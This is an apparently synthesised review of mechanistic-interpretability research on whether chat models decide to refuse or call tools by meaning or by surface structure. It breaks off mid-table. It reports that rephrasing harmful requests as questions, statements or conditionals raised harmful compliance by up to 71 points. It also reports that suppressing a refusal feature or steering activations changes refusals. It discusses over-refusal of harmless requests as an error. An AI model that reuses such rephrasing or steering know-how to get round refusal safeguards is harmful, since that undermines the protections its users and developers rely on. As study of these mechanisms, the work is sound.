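# Do chat models refuse and call tools by checking meaning or by matching structure? The mechanistic evidence

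## The two decisions and the methods used to study them

A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The same training teaches it to refuse some requests, such as one for instructions on building a pipe bomb. A newer decision is whether to call a tool, an outside function (such as a web search, a database query or a money transfer) that the model can call by writing a structured request instead of an ordinary reply. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, when the only available tool checks sales of Nintendo Switch games. The model should reply in text that the tool can't answer the question.

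Papers on tool use often describe declining a tool as refusal too, but the two decisions differ. A model refuses when it declines to fulfil a request because the request is harmful or looks harmful. It declines a tool when it replies in text because the available tool does not serve the request or because the request needs no tool. The typical error in refusal is over-refusal, turning away a harmless question such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer. The typical error in tool use is over-calling, calling a tool when nothing warrants it, such as querying the Switch catalogue about a PlayStation game. That mistake does little harm, but Liu and colleagues also describe a user who asks for a refund when the model's only tool transfers funds, so a mistaken call could move money.

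It is still an open question what in the prompt determines these decisions. The model may respond to meaning, computing somewhere in its layers that a bomb recipe would do harm or that a Switch tool has no PlayStation prices. Or it may respond to form, such as details that happen to fill the tool's parameters, the grammar of a command, or wording that resembles requests it learned to refuse in training. Both accounts predict the same behaviour on most everyday prompts, so transcripts alone seldom show which is correct. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, trace the decision through the model itself. This requires the model's weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and very little from the largest commercial systems. "Decision" is the field's shorthand for whichever output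 the computation makes most likely, and does not imply deliberation.

### From prompt to first token

A language model receives the developer's rules, the tool definitions and the user's message as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A chat template, a fixed pattern of text and special marker tokens, joins them. Liu and colleagues set out the sequence for Qwen3, an open-weight model family from Alibaba. It begins with a marker that opens the system section and a notice that the model may call functions. The tool's definition comes next, with a name, a description and the parameters, which in their example are a game title and a region. After that come a passage prescribing the exact format of a call, the markers that close the system section and open the user's turn, the user's question, and the markers that open the assistant's turn. At the last position, the model computes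 a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and it generates the reply one token at a time.

The scaffold is everything in an agent's prompt that surrounds the user's request, namely the role instructions, the tool definitions and the format template for calls. It can be much longer than the request. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts typical agent prompts at several hundred tokens. Some of its tests used multi-turn conversations with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools.

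A model's choice between calling a tool and replying in text often shows in one token. Qwen3 opens every call with a special token used only for that. ToolACE-2.5-8B and Watt-Tool-8B, two tool-calling models that their developers built on Meta's Llama 3.1, open a call with a left square bracket. Liu and colleagues found that in over 98 per cent of the cases where the models declined a tool, the Qwen3 models started with "The", "I", "None" or "It", and the other two with "The" or "I". Refusals of harmful requests also tend to open with stock phrases, so the opening token can be used to identify them too.

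A researcher can therefore run the model once on the prompt and look at the most likely next token, without generating the rest of the reply. The tool invocation rate is the share of test cases in which that token is the one that opens a tool call. Liu and colleagues also use a finer measure, the log-probability of the tool-call token minus that of the most likely declining word. This difference captures shifts too small to change the outcome, and using it avoids counting a badly formatted call as a decision to decline.

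Both teams ran their main experiments with Qwen3's "thinking mode" off, because a model that writes out its reasoning first does not reveal the decision in its first token. The first token also does not show which values the model would have put into the call. Liu and colleagues checked the full replies on their basic dataset and found no case in which the opening token led to a call to an invented tool, so the first-token measure seems sound for their models. It is less reliable for harmful requests, since a reply that opens with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal a sentence later.

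### Separating meaning from form

The result of a semantic check depends on what the request means, such as whether it is harmful or whether the tool serves the request's goal. Structural matching depends instead on form, such as whether details in the request fill the tool's parameters.

For tools, Liu and colleagues define both notions precisely. A tool has a function and a set of parameters; a query has a goal and a set of attributes, which are the concrete details the user mentions. The tool is semantically irrelevant if its function does not help achieve the goal. The query and tool are structurally aligned if attributes and parameters match one to one, with each attribute a valid value for its parameter. In the PlayStation example, "Spider-Man" fills the game title and "Canadian" fills the region, with nothing left over, so the two are structurally aligned even though the tool does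 not help achieve the user's goal.

Crossing the two properties gives a two-by-two test. Keep the user's question about the Canadian PlayStation Store fixed and vary the tool:

| | Parameters fit the request (title, region) | Parameters do not fit (title, whether to include downloadable content) |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant tool (PlayStation sales)** | Semantic check: call. Structural matching: call. | Semantic check: call. Structural matching: no call. |
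| **Irrelevant tool (Switch sales)** | Semantic check: no call. Structural matching: call. | Semantic check: no call. Structural matching: no call. |

Earlier benchmarks mostly tested irrelevance by pairing a query with a random tool from a pool. Such a tool is nearly always irrelevant and also has parameters that don't fit the query, so a model would rarely call it whether it checked meaning or matched parameters. Low call rates on these pairs therefore don't favour either account. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues built SABEval, a dataset that includes irrelevant tools whose parameters do fit the query.

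They did not test a relevant tool whose parameters do not fit. This is understandable, because the result would be hard to interpret. A model that lacks a required detail has a good reason to ask for it before calling anything, whatever it has computed about relevance. The default prompts of ToolACE-2.5-8B and Watt-Tool-8B even instruct the model to point out missing parameters. Still, without this test, the evidence for structural matching comes mainly from models making calls they should not make, and much less from models failing to make warranted calls.

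The same reasoning applies to refusal, where a request's meaning can be harmful or harmless and its form suspicious or innocuous. A harmful request in bland or unusual wording should trigger a refusal if the model checks meaning, but not if it matches form. A harmless request in suspicious wording, such as the one about the frozen computer process, should have the opposite result. A third account is that neither computation is needed to trigger a tool call, because the scaffold makes calling the default and something in the request may or may not suppress it.

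Some cues fit neither class cleanly. A model that reacts to the alarming word "kill" is responding to the meaning of a word but not to the meaning of the request. A shared topic is another such cue. The Switch tool and the PlayStation question are both about discounts on console games, and a model could call the tool because of that resemblance, without matching any parameters or checking any goal. Liu and colleagues tried to rule this out by moving some of the user's details out of the parameter list and into the tool's description. The tool's text then resembled the query more closely, yet the models called it less often. Structural matching in their sense ignores the user's goal, but it still depends on some meaning, since a model must in some way encode that Canada is a region before "Canadian" can fill that slot.

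Researchers have long worried that language models might rely on surface cues. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, define shortcut learning as the use of simple, non-robust decision rules in practical tasks. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reviews it in earlier models, most with fewer than a billion parameters, using natural language inference as its example. In that task, a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, and it can score well by, for example, counting the words the two sentences share. Liu and colleagues describe structural alignment as a shortcut of the same kind.

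### What lies inside the model

Chat models are nearly all transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe the parts that matter here. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to that vector:

stream after layer ℓ = stream after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

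The stream at any depth is therefore the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers so far have added. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can isolate one component's contribution and remove or replace it.

An attention head copies information from some token positions to others, in proportion to its attention weights. "Nintendo" and "PlayStation" are at different positions, so the model needs attention heads to bring their information together before it can compare them. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It transforms what the residual stream holds there and writes the result back, and it often retrieves facts.

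Activations are the numbers that the network computes on a particular input. A direction is a vector in the residual stream along which activations vary with some property. To find a refusal direction, researchers usually average the activations over prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average over prompts that it answers. Projecting a new activation onto this direction gives a score for how strongly the property is present. Much of the work on harmful requests uses a refusal direction of this kind.

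Subtraction works only if the researcher already has a property in mind, while sparse features come from a more open-ended search. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates any given activation by adding together a few of them. A transcoder uses a similar method to approximate how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. The name is a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no causal role.

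### Present and used

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. If a probe can tell relevant tools from irrelevant ones on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this in models for natural language inference. It compared models trained on ordinary data with models trained on control data in which a linguistic property could not help with the task, and probes recovered the property about equally well from both. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that a more elaborate probe may also infer features that the network itself never uses. So if a probe detects that a tool is irrelevant when the model is about to call it anyway, the information is still present, but the probe cannot show whether the model ignored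 this information or other factors outweighed it.

To show that a model uses a component, a researcher has to intervene on it. The bluntest intervention is ablation, which removes the component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value. If ablating certain attention heads stops the model from calling tools, those heads were necessary for the calls. If ablation changes nothing, the heads may still contribute, because transformers often carry the same information along several routes. According to Barez and colleagues, the components researchers identify for a behaviour together typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of its variation.

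Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists four other names for it, including "causal tracing". In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In a third run, the researcher feeds in the Colosseum sentence but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that single activation was sufficient to carry the difference. Repeating the swap across layers and positions shows where the model holds the information that determines its answer. Doing this for thousands of attention weights takes too long, so Liu and colleagues estimate each effect from gradients, a method called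 attribution patching.

Gong and colleagues used patching on pairs of coding prompts that differ in one verb. Qwen3-8B calls the tool when the user asks it to "write" a function and replies in text when the user asks it to "discuss" one. Copying the layer 24 activation at the last prompt position from a "write" prompt into a "discuss" prompt produced a tool call in every held-out case.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations or subtracting one from them. Gong and colleagues averaged the difference in activations at layer 24 over 300 prompt pairs. Adding the resulting vector switched tool calls on, and subtracting it switched them off. Such tests need a control because adding any large enough vector might disturb a network. When the team tested the same vector on web search, database and email tools, a random vector of equal length changed none of the decisions.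 This is good evidence that the vector influences the decision causally, but it doesn't explain how. Barez and colleagues caution that a steering vector can move several features at once or act through a pathway that does not correspond to a clean mechanism.

An intervention alone also doesn't reveal what was changed. Patching shows that the model uses whatever differs between two runs, and that depends on the choice of prompts. Replacing the Switch tool with a PlayStation tool that has the same parameters changes the tool's relevance, along with a few words of its name and description. Replacing the region parameter with one about downloadable content changes the tool's fit. But replacing "write" with "discuss" changes both the wording and the user's goal, so a patch between those runs transfers both.

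## The case that tool calls follow structural matching

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether models respond to form by changing one of a tool's parameters and leaving the request and the tool's function alone. Their results, from thousands of cases, are the strongest behavioural evidence for structural matching in tool use. The experiments support well their claim that models tend to call an irrelevant tool whenever the details in the request can fill its parameters, which they call structural alignment bias. They also conclude that models do this "instead of genuinely recognizing the necessity of semantic relevance". That conclusion is too strong, because in the basic test every model declined the irrelevant tool more often than it called it.

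### How SABEval isolates parameter fit

Structural alignment means that the user's details and the tool's parameters match one to one (a bijection), so a single leftover detail or empty parameter breaks it.

To build SABEval, Liu and colleagues took tools from two existing benchmarks, dropped those with nested parameters and made every remaining parameter required. They then turned each tool into a template by replacing its subject with a placeholder. For example, a tool that finds a basketball player's profile from a full name became a template for finding any athlete's profile, and they filled the placeholder with twelve sports. The resulting tools all take the name as their only parameter, but each covers a different sport, so none can replace another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote at least five requests for each tool. Every request had to name the sport and supply values for exactly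 the tool's parameters.

Each test case pairs a request written for one tool with a sibling of that tool, such as a question about a cricketer with the basketball tool. There are 5,050 cases, from 101 templates with ten sibling pairs each and five requests per pair. The right tool is never available, so every call is an error. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model called the tool. The last column comes from an extended version in which every tool has four more parameters and every request supplies values for them.

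| Model | Randomly paired tool | SABEval | SABEval, four added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 40.0 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 34.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04 | 41.9 | 90.4 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12 | 40.7 | 71.5 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00 | 10.5 | 40.0 |

The differences are large, but the table alone doesn't establish that parameter fit causes them. Sibling tools are much closer to the request in topic than random tools are, so the jump between the first two columns could come from topic, fit or both. In the basic set, 46 of the 101 templates have only one parameter, and when that parameter is a name, alignment means little more than that the request contains one. The rise in the last column may also occur because the longer requests contain more details that agree with the tool, while the mismatch is still only one sport or one console, making it easier for a model to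 miss.

### Changing one parameter

To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues kept each request and changed the tool's parameters. In the PlayStation example, substitution replaces the Switch tool's region parameter with one for downloadable content. Removal deletes region, and addition keeps it and appends the downloadable-content parameter. All three break the bijection. They ran the test on the version of SABEval with one added parameter, with these results (percentage of cases in which the model called the tool):

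| Model | Original | Addition | Removal | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.4 | 52.9 | 33.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.4 | 46.2 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4 | 50.2 | 35.3 | 29.9 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 54.7 | 30.1 | 35.5 | 28.4 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 18.5 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 3.2 |

Substitution had the largest effect in every model except Watt-Tool-8B, where addition had a slightly larger effect. Liu and colleagues report a relative fall under substitution of 58 per cent for Qwen3-8B (57 when calculated from the plotted rates) and 83 per cent for Watt-Tool-8B. The rate fell by about half in the other three models. The tool's name and function stayed the same, as did the length of the request, so differences in topic or length can't account for much of this.

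So parameter fit has a causal effect on the calls, but it doesn't explain all of them. With one parameter swapped, Qwen3-8B still called the wrong tool in 23 per cent of cases, several hundred times its rate with random tools. Those cases are no longer aligned by the strict definition, so something else must be producing the calls. Possible causes include the shared topic and partial fit, because the tools in this test have between two and five parameters and Liu and colleagues changed only one at a time. Replacing all the parameters at once would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

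Addition and substitution also leave a required parameter without a value, which is a good reason to ask before calling, so part of their effect may not come from a shortcut. Removal best answers this objection because every remaining parameter has a value, and the change only leaves one of the user's details without a matching parameter. Calls still fell by 42 to 51 per cent in the three Qwen3 models, 35 per cent in ToolACE-2.5-8B and 56 per cent in Watt-Tool-8B.

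The gap seems to matter mostly when the prompt draws attention to it. Addition cut calls by 45 per cent in ToolACE-2.5-8B and 86 per cent in Watt-Tool-8B, whose default prompts tell them to point out missing parameters. It cut calls by only 13 to 17 per cent in the Qwen3 models, whose default prompt has no such instruction.

Meaning could also explain the effect of removing a parameter, though. A sales checker that can't take a region is less useful to somebody asking about Canada, whichever console it covers. A model that roughly estimated how much of the request a tool can handle would also call it less often after the removal, without matching details to parameters one by one.

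### The flattening test

The text of aligned tools also resembles the request more closely. Liu and colleagues check this by moving details from the parameter list into the tool's description, which they call flattening. In one case, the user wants hiking shoes for a man with overpronation, and the only tool recommends sandals, with parameters for foot condition and gender. The flattened tool recommends "male sandals" and has a parameter only for foot condition. Its description now contains one of the user's details, and the model has one fewer value to fill in.

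They applied this to the version of SABEval with four added parameters. They measured similarity as the cosine between embeddings of the tool and the request, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent a text's content. Flattening four parameters raised the average similarity from 52.3 to 63.1, on a scale where identical vectors score 100. Over the same range, Qwen3-8B's call rate fell from 83.1 to 57.1 per cent. The call rates of the other four models also fell, although ToolACE-2.5-8B's rose slightly along the way. If overall similarity were driving the calls, the rates should have risen.

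That rules out similarity as the whole explanation, but judging by the same results, it seems to contribute. A tool with four added parameters and four flattened ones has as many parameters left to fill as a tool in the basic set, so the call rates should be about equal if the number of filled parameters determined the outcome. Qwen3-8B called the flattened tools 57 per cent of the time and the basic ones 34 per cent, and all five models called the flattened tools more often, by 14 to 29 percentage points. The comparison isn't clean, because the requests are longer in the flattened cases, but details that match the description appear to encourage a call even when the tool has no parameter for them.

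Flattening one parameter lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by about 5 points, while removing one in the earlier test lowered it by 27. The tools in the flattening test had more parameters, so each one should matter less. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that losing a parameter has little effect as long as the description still covers the user's detail. That behaviour is closer to a rough judgement of whether the tool covers everything the user mentioned than to the bijection in the definition.

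### Prompts, reasoning and model size

Qwen3's default prompt doesn't mention that the tools might be unsuitable, which could explain some of its errors. Adding an instruction to point out when no tool can be used lowered Qwen3-8B's error rate on held-out basic cases from 30.4 to 19.9 per cent. But ToolACE-2.5-8B's default prompt already contains nearly the same instruction, and that model made about as many errors as the larger Qwen3 models. The missing instruction therefore explains some of the errors but not the whole bias.

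Writing out reasoning first also reduces errors. Liu and colleagues switched on thinking mode for ten templates, or about 250 cases with one added parameter. Error rates fell from 47.2 to 30.8 per cent in Qwen3-8B and from 50.8 to 29.2 per cent in Qwen3-14B. Substituting a parameter then roughly halved the remaining errors, to 15.6 and 14.0 per cent. So the models still respond to parameter fit even after reasoning about the tool, at least in a sample of this size.

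Larger models did no better, apart from a lower error rate at 8B. On the cases with one added parameter, the error rates for Qwen3 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B were 60.4, 53.4, 60.4 and 62.2 per cent. Substitution cut the 32B model's rate to 34.5 per cent, and the pattern was much the same in the smaller models.

SABEval has no results for commercial systems. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) offers indirect evidence from a test that included GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. The test added irrelevant functions to the ones models needed for multi-step tasks. Irrelevant functions that shared variables with the needed ones hurt performance the most in most models. Unconnected functions had mixed effects, and GPT-5 did better with them than with no extra functions. This looks similar to structural matching, but functions that share variables are probably related in topic too. A model choosing among several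 functions also faces a different decision than it does when it should decline the only tool it has.

### The declines that parameter fit cannot explain

Every case in SABEval is aligned, so parameter mismatch can't explain any correct decline. Qwen3-8B correctly declined about two thirds of the basic cases and Watt-Tool-8B about nine tenths. If tool calls depended on parameter fit alone, both models would have called the tool almost every time.

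Some of the cases show directly that the tool's function matters. Liu and colleagues replaced the sibling tool with the one that serves the request, kept the parameters the same, and collected cases in which a model declined the sibling tool but called the replacement. Parameter fit is identical within each pair, so it can't have changed the decision. They sampled 500 of these cases to study how attention carries the signals for semantic checking and structural matching. They describe the two signals as competing, which fits the data better than the claim that models don't recognise relevance.

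However, the semantic check may be shallow. SABEval's rules required every request to contain the exact name of its own class, and the sibling tool's name contains a different class name. A model could decline by detecting that the request has "cricket" where the tool has "basketball", without working out what the user is trying to do. SABEval has no cases that describe the goal without using the class name, which would be a harder test.

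The models often name the mismatch in their replies. One Qwen3 model explained that its function compares VR headsets, not drones. Watt-Tool-8B said in one reply both that the question lacked required parameters and that the function was for basketball, not lacrosse. The first reason should be false under SABEval's rules, since every request supplies every parameter. The models write these explanations after the opening token has settled the decision, so the explanations are weak evidence of what caused it, but they confirm that the models can identify the mismatch.

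### How other benchmarks choose irrelevant tools

Other work suggests that unrelated tools make the test too easy. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) tested function selection with lists of up to 64 candidates, padded with functions on distant topics. Its system chose the right function in 98.4 per cent of 1,800 decisions, and none of its 29 errors involved choosing an added function. On a separate set of 100 cases, where it had to decide whether a function applied at all, its accuracy was 52 per cent. *RGFC* (2026) also draws its distractors at random, and acknowledges that this may understate the difficulty of real collections, where many tools have similar names and overlapping parameters.

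Liu and colleagues criticise several benchmarks for pairing questions with random tools. One is BFCL, which Patil, Mao and colleagues introduced in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* as a standard test of function calling. It has an irrelevance category in which the model should call no tools. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, agree that the tools in this category are often largely unrelated to the question, yet the eight openly available models they tested got only 36.5 to 79.8 per cent of its cases right. Those models, which include Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, are older than Qwen3, and the scoring differs. Even so, Liu and colleagues found almost no errors with random pairing, so purely random tools seem unlikely to explain so many errors here.

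*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) examined three fine-tuned models on 240 irrelevance cases from BFCL and found 17, 11 and 6 wrong calls. In every wrong call, the tool's name or parameters overlapped with the request. One model answered a request about traffic laws in Texas by calling a tool named "lawsuit_search". This is consistent with structural matching, but because the count doesn't separate names from parameters, it is equally consistent with the models responding to topic.

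Ross and colleagues designed the When2Call benchmark to use close mismatches. They gave a language model a tool's specification and asked it to write a related question that the tool couldn't answer. For a student records tool, for example, the question might be about grades. This keeps the topic close but doesn't control parameter fit, so the benchmark can't separate the two either. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) also includes tools that are "relevant but wrong", such as one that creates a calendar event when the task is to update an existing one. Such tools will usually differ from the right tool in their parameters as well as their function.

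Unlike SABEval, When2Call includes relevant tools whose parameters the request does not fill. For 1,062 of its 3,652 test questions, Ross and colleagues rewrote a request that the tool could serve so that it left out one required detail. The correct response is to ask for that detail. If models called tools only when the request's details matched the tool's parameters one to one, they would rarely call here. Ross and colleagues found unwanted calls on many of these questions and attributed them to over-eagerness. Their test compares the probabilities of four written answers, so its rates can't be compared with SABEval's, but the result agrees with the small effect of parameter addition on the Qwen3 models. In both tests, a related tool with most of its parameters filled was often enough to produce a call.

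The choice of benchmark also affects interpretability work. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), which looks for early signs of the tool decision in two reasoning models, uses When2Call and a second set that combines BFCL's irrelevance cases with its simple solvable ones. In the solvable cases, the tool is relevant to the request and its parameters fit the request, so an internal signal that distinguishes these cases from the irrelevance cases could be tracking relevance, parameter fit or the decision itself.

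Liu and colleagues leave open whether the bias comes from general pre-training or from later training on tool use. Ross and colleagues suspect the tool-use data, because most public datasets contain many examples of calling a tool and few of declining one. When they added preference training on When2Call examples, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on BFCL's irrelevance cases rose from 36.3 to 78.1 per cent. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) found that training small models to decline when a needed tool was absent did not teach them to decline off-topic requests. Their scores on BFCL's irrelevance cases recovered only when the training examples contained the right cue, such as a tool that nearly fits the request. A model that had learned to check whether any tool serves the user's goal should have declined in both cases. The results therefore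 suggest that models of up to about 4 billion parameters learn to decline in response to particular cues, though whether the request fits a tool's parameters need not be one of them.

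## The case that refusal depends on wording and grammar

Just as SABEval holds a tool's function fixed and varies its parameters, the matching test for refusal holds the harm in a request fixed and varies how the user phrases it. Researchers have studied three kinds of cue this way. The first is grammar, meaning whether the request is a command, a question or a statement. The second is alarming words, such as "bomb" or "kill", which can also appear in harmless requests. The third is familiar harmless content, meaning the ordinary part of the harmful requests in a model's safety training, such as making a video or opening a filing cabinet, which the model may have learned to associate with refusing. Only grammar is strictly a matter of form, because words and topics also carry some meaning.

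### One request in eight grammatical forms

*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of grammar. It uses JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on related topics, all phrased as commands. A language model rewrote each command in seven other forms: questions in three tenses, a passive question, a statement, a conditional and a version built around a noun instead of a verb. The researchers then gave the harmful requests in all eight forms to 16 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

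Each model replied to every harmful request ten times, and a request counted as answered if any reply contained harmful content. Every model answered more requests when they were phrased in the form that worked best against it than when they were phrased as commands. The increase ranged from 15 percentage points in Tulu-3 70B to 71 points in Apertus 8B. The same form worked best against all 16 models, so the increases are unlikely to come from picking the highest of seven noisy results. Larger models were not reliably less affected, since the larger model had the larger increase in three of the families.

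Counting the worst of ten replies makes refusal look more fragile than it is in a single conversation. If a model answers a request one time in ten, it has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of answering at least once in ten independent attempts. In Gemma-2 2B, the small Google model that the team studied most closely, the increase was 60 points over ten attempts. When the model gave only its most likely reply, the increase was 24 points, still a large change for requests whose harm stayed the same.

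Klerings and colleagues then checked whether the activations still distinguish harmful from harmless requests when the grammar changes. At each layer they averaged a request's activations over all token positions to get a vector h, and compared it with the average for harmful and for harmless training requests:

score = cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)

If the mean score across layers was positive, the probe classified the request as harmful. The team computed the two averages from commands only and tested the probe on held-out requests in all eight forms. It was right about 70 per cent of the time in each form, even though refusal varied widely between forms.

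The team concludes that harm recognition is intact, but a score of 70 per cent is weak support for that when guessing would score 50. Each form had only about 60 held-out requests. The rewrites also keep most of the original content words, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt might track vocabulary rather than harm. The result is still evidence against the simple explanation that unusual grammar erases information about a request's content from the activations.

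### A feature for commands

To find what connects grammar to refusal, the team searched Gemma-2 2B for sparse features that satisfy two conditions: they raise the refusal signal, and their activity varies with grammar. The refusal signal R is the projection of the residual stream at layer 15 onto a refusal direction from earlier work. For each feature in layers 1 to 5, they estimated how much a small increase in that feature would raise R, by multiplying the feature's direction dᵢ with the gradient of R:

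RGᵢ = dᵢ · ∇ₓR

They averaged this value over harmful requests that the model had answered. These requests lie close to the boundary between answering and refusing, where a small change can alter the outcome. In requests that the model already refuses, the search might pick up features that merely result from refusal.

For the grammar condition, the team measured each feature's average activity on commands and on conditional sentences from separate text collections, and dropped those that showed no difference. From the remaining features in each layer, they took the 50 that would raise R the most and were more active on commands. They then read the automatically generated labels and picked the features that seemed to concern grammar or phrasing. Their main example is feature 3347 in layer 5, labeled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands".

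The grammar filter is loose because any difference above zero passes. The commands came from television dialogue and Wikipedia discussions, while the conditionals came from a different collection, so a feature could pass because it responds to genre. The evidence therefore depends heavily on the labels, which Klerings and colleagues themselves treat as rough summaries.

Gemma-2 2B answered 97 of the 700 harmful requests that were not commands. When the team amplified feature 3347 throughout the prompt, the model refused all 97. Amplifying randomly chosen features by the same amount produced refusals an average of 18 per cent of the time. Amplifying feature 3347 also made the model refuse 49 to 66 per cent of the harmless requests it had answered, depending on their grammatical form.

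The team found comparable features in two larger models. In Qwen-2.5 7B, amplifying them turned 97 per cent of answered harmful requests and 58 per cent of harmless ones into refusals. In Llama-3.1 8B, the figures were 98 and 44 per cent. But the labels of these features mention "instructions" and "getting guidance", which are less clearly about grammar, since a user can seek guidance with a how-to question as well as with a command.

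Random features are also a weak control. The team selected feature 3347 because it raises the refusal signal, then set its strength to the value that raised the signal most, so a high refusal rate was almost guaranteed. A stronger control would be a feature that raises the signal just as much but does not respond to grammar. If amplifying that feature gave the same pattern, the pattern would be little evidence about grammar. The experiment shows that a feature more active on commands can drive refusal, but not how much of the ordinary difference between commands and questions depends on that feature.

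### The "soft AND-gate"

Klerings and colleagues explain the gap between harmful and harmless requests with a "soft AND-gate", in which refusal depends on a harm signal and a command signal together. In their account, harmful requests already have a strong harm signal, so amplifying the command feature makes the model refuse all of them. The harmless requests in JBB-Behaviors resemble harmful ones but have a weaker harm signal, so the same amplification makes the model refuse only some of them.

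A control with everyday commands supports part of this. Three models each responded ten times to 60 harmless requests phrased as commands. Two never refused and the third refused about 1 per cent of the time, so phrasing a request as a command does not by itself set off refusal.

The reverse intervention had much less effect. Gemma-2 2B refused all 100 harmful commands, and suppressing feature 3347 made it comply with 23 of them. Only 8 of those 23 replies contained harmful content. In the others, the model complied harmlessly, for instance by lamenting something it was told to praise. Suppressing the corresponding feature in Llama-3.1 8B changed only 3 per cent of refusals.

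The team nonetheless concludes that syntax appears to be "a necessary but not sufficient condition for refusal", but its own counts contradict the word "necessary". Gemma-2 2B refused 603 of the 700 harmful requests that were not commands, including 98 of the 100 statements, and it still refused most harmful commands after the team suppressed the feature.

A weighted sum fits these results at least as well as an AND-gate:

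refuse if a × (harm signal) + b × (command signal) > threshold

If a is large compared with b, most harmful requests pass the threshold whatever their grammar, and grammar affects the outcome only in borderline cases. Under the sum, amplifying the command feature enough would make the model refuse even everyday requests with almost no harm signal, whereas under a true AND-gate the model would still answer them. The team tested everyday requests only with the feature at its natural strength, so its data can't distinguish the two accounts.

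The feature may not represent commands as such, either. Gemma-2 2B refused 25 of the 100 harmless commands and 30 of the 100 harmless statements, but only 8 to 17 in each of the other forms. The model therefore refuses commands and statements most often, whether or not the request is harmful. Their common trait may be that they express the request directly, a possibility Klerings and colleagues also raise.

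### Commands in the training data

This sensitivity probably comes from post-training, the further training that produces a chat model. Klerings and colleagues classified the last sentence of each English user prompt in three open post-training collections as a command or a question. Depending on the training stage, commands made up 81 to 87 per cent of these sentences in Olmo-3's data, 59 to 81 per cent in Apertus's and 60 to 82 per cent in Tulu-3's. The active voice accounted for 96 to 97 per cent of the sentences.

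This imbalance fits the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it. The safety examples for Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 are split more evenly between commands and questions than the rest of the data, yet both model families are still sensitive to grammar. The team attributes this to the many commands elsewhere in the data. But most of those are ordinary requests that the model learns to fulfil, so they should encourage it to comply with commands, as the team suggests when discussing another result. The team's retraining experiment, which varied the grammar of the safety examples, is better evidence that the data matters. Versions of Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 saved after the first stage of post-training were already sensitive to grammar, and later stages reduced the effect for some forms and increased it for others.

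Training can also tie grammar to a topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2 models on facts in which each topic had its own syntactic template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The models completed 92 to 94 per cent of the facts correctly with the usual template, but only 40 to 51 per cent with another topic's template. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the usual template barely lowered the score, so the template could outweigh the meaning of the sentence. The researchers deliberately built this correlation into the data, but they also found signs of similar associations in existing models. Using templates from topics where refusals are rare in training could change how often a model refused.

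### The harmless remainder of harmful requests

Safety training might also attach refusal to the ordinary content of a harmful request. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. A model that learns to refuse it may associate refusal with the deception, but also with making videos or with the phrase "Can you help me". They use the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless wording that remains after removing whatever signals harmful intent.

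GPT-4o extracted these triggers from the harmful training requests, and the team kept only those that GPT-4o was willing to answer. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about retrieving documents from a filing cabinet "legally and securely". GPT-4o then paraphrased each trigger at three levels. Level 1 keeps every element of the trigger, level 2 may drop one, and level 3 may drop several. The level 3 paraphrase of the filing cabinet trigger is only a general question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

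The team trained two models to refuse harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B from which another developer had largely removed refusals, and the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The table gives the percentage of triggers and paraphrases that each model refused. For the last column, the team also trained the models on helpful replies to harmless requests, weighted 0.8 against 0.2 for the refusals.

| Model and prompt | Before this training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and helpful replies |
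|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, trigger | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
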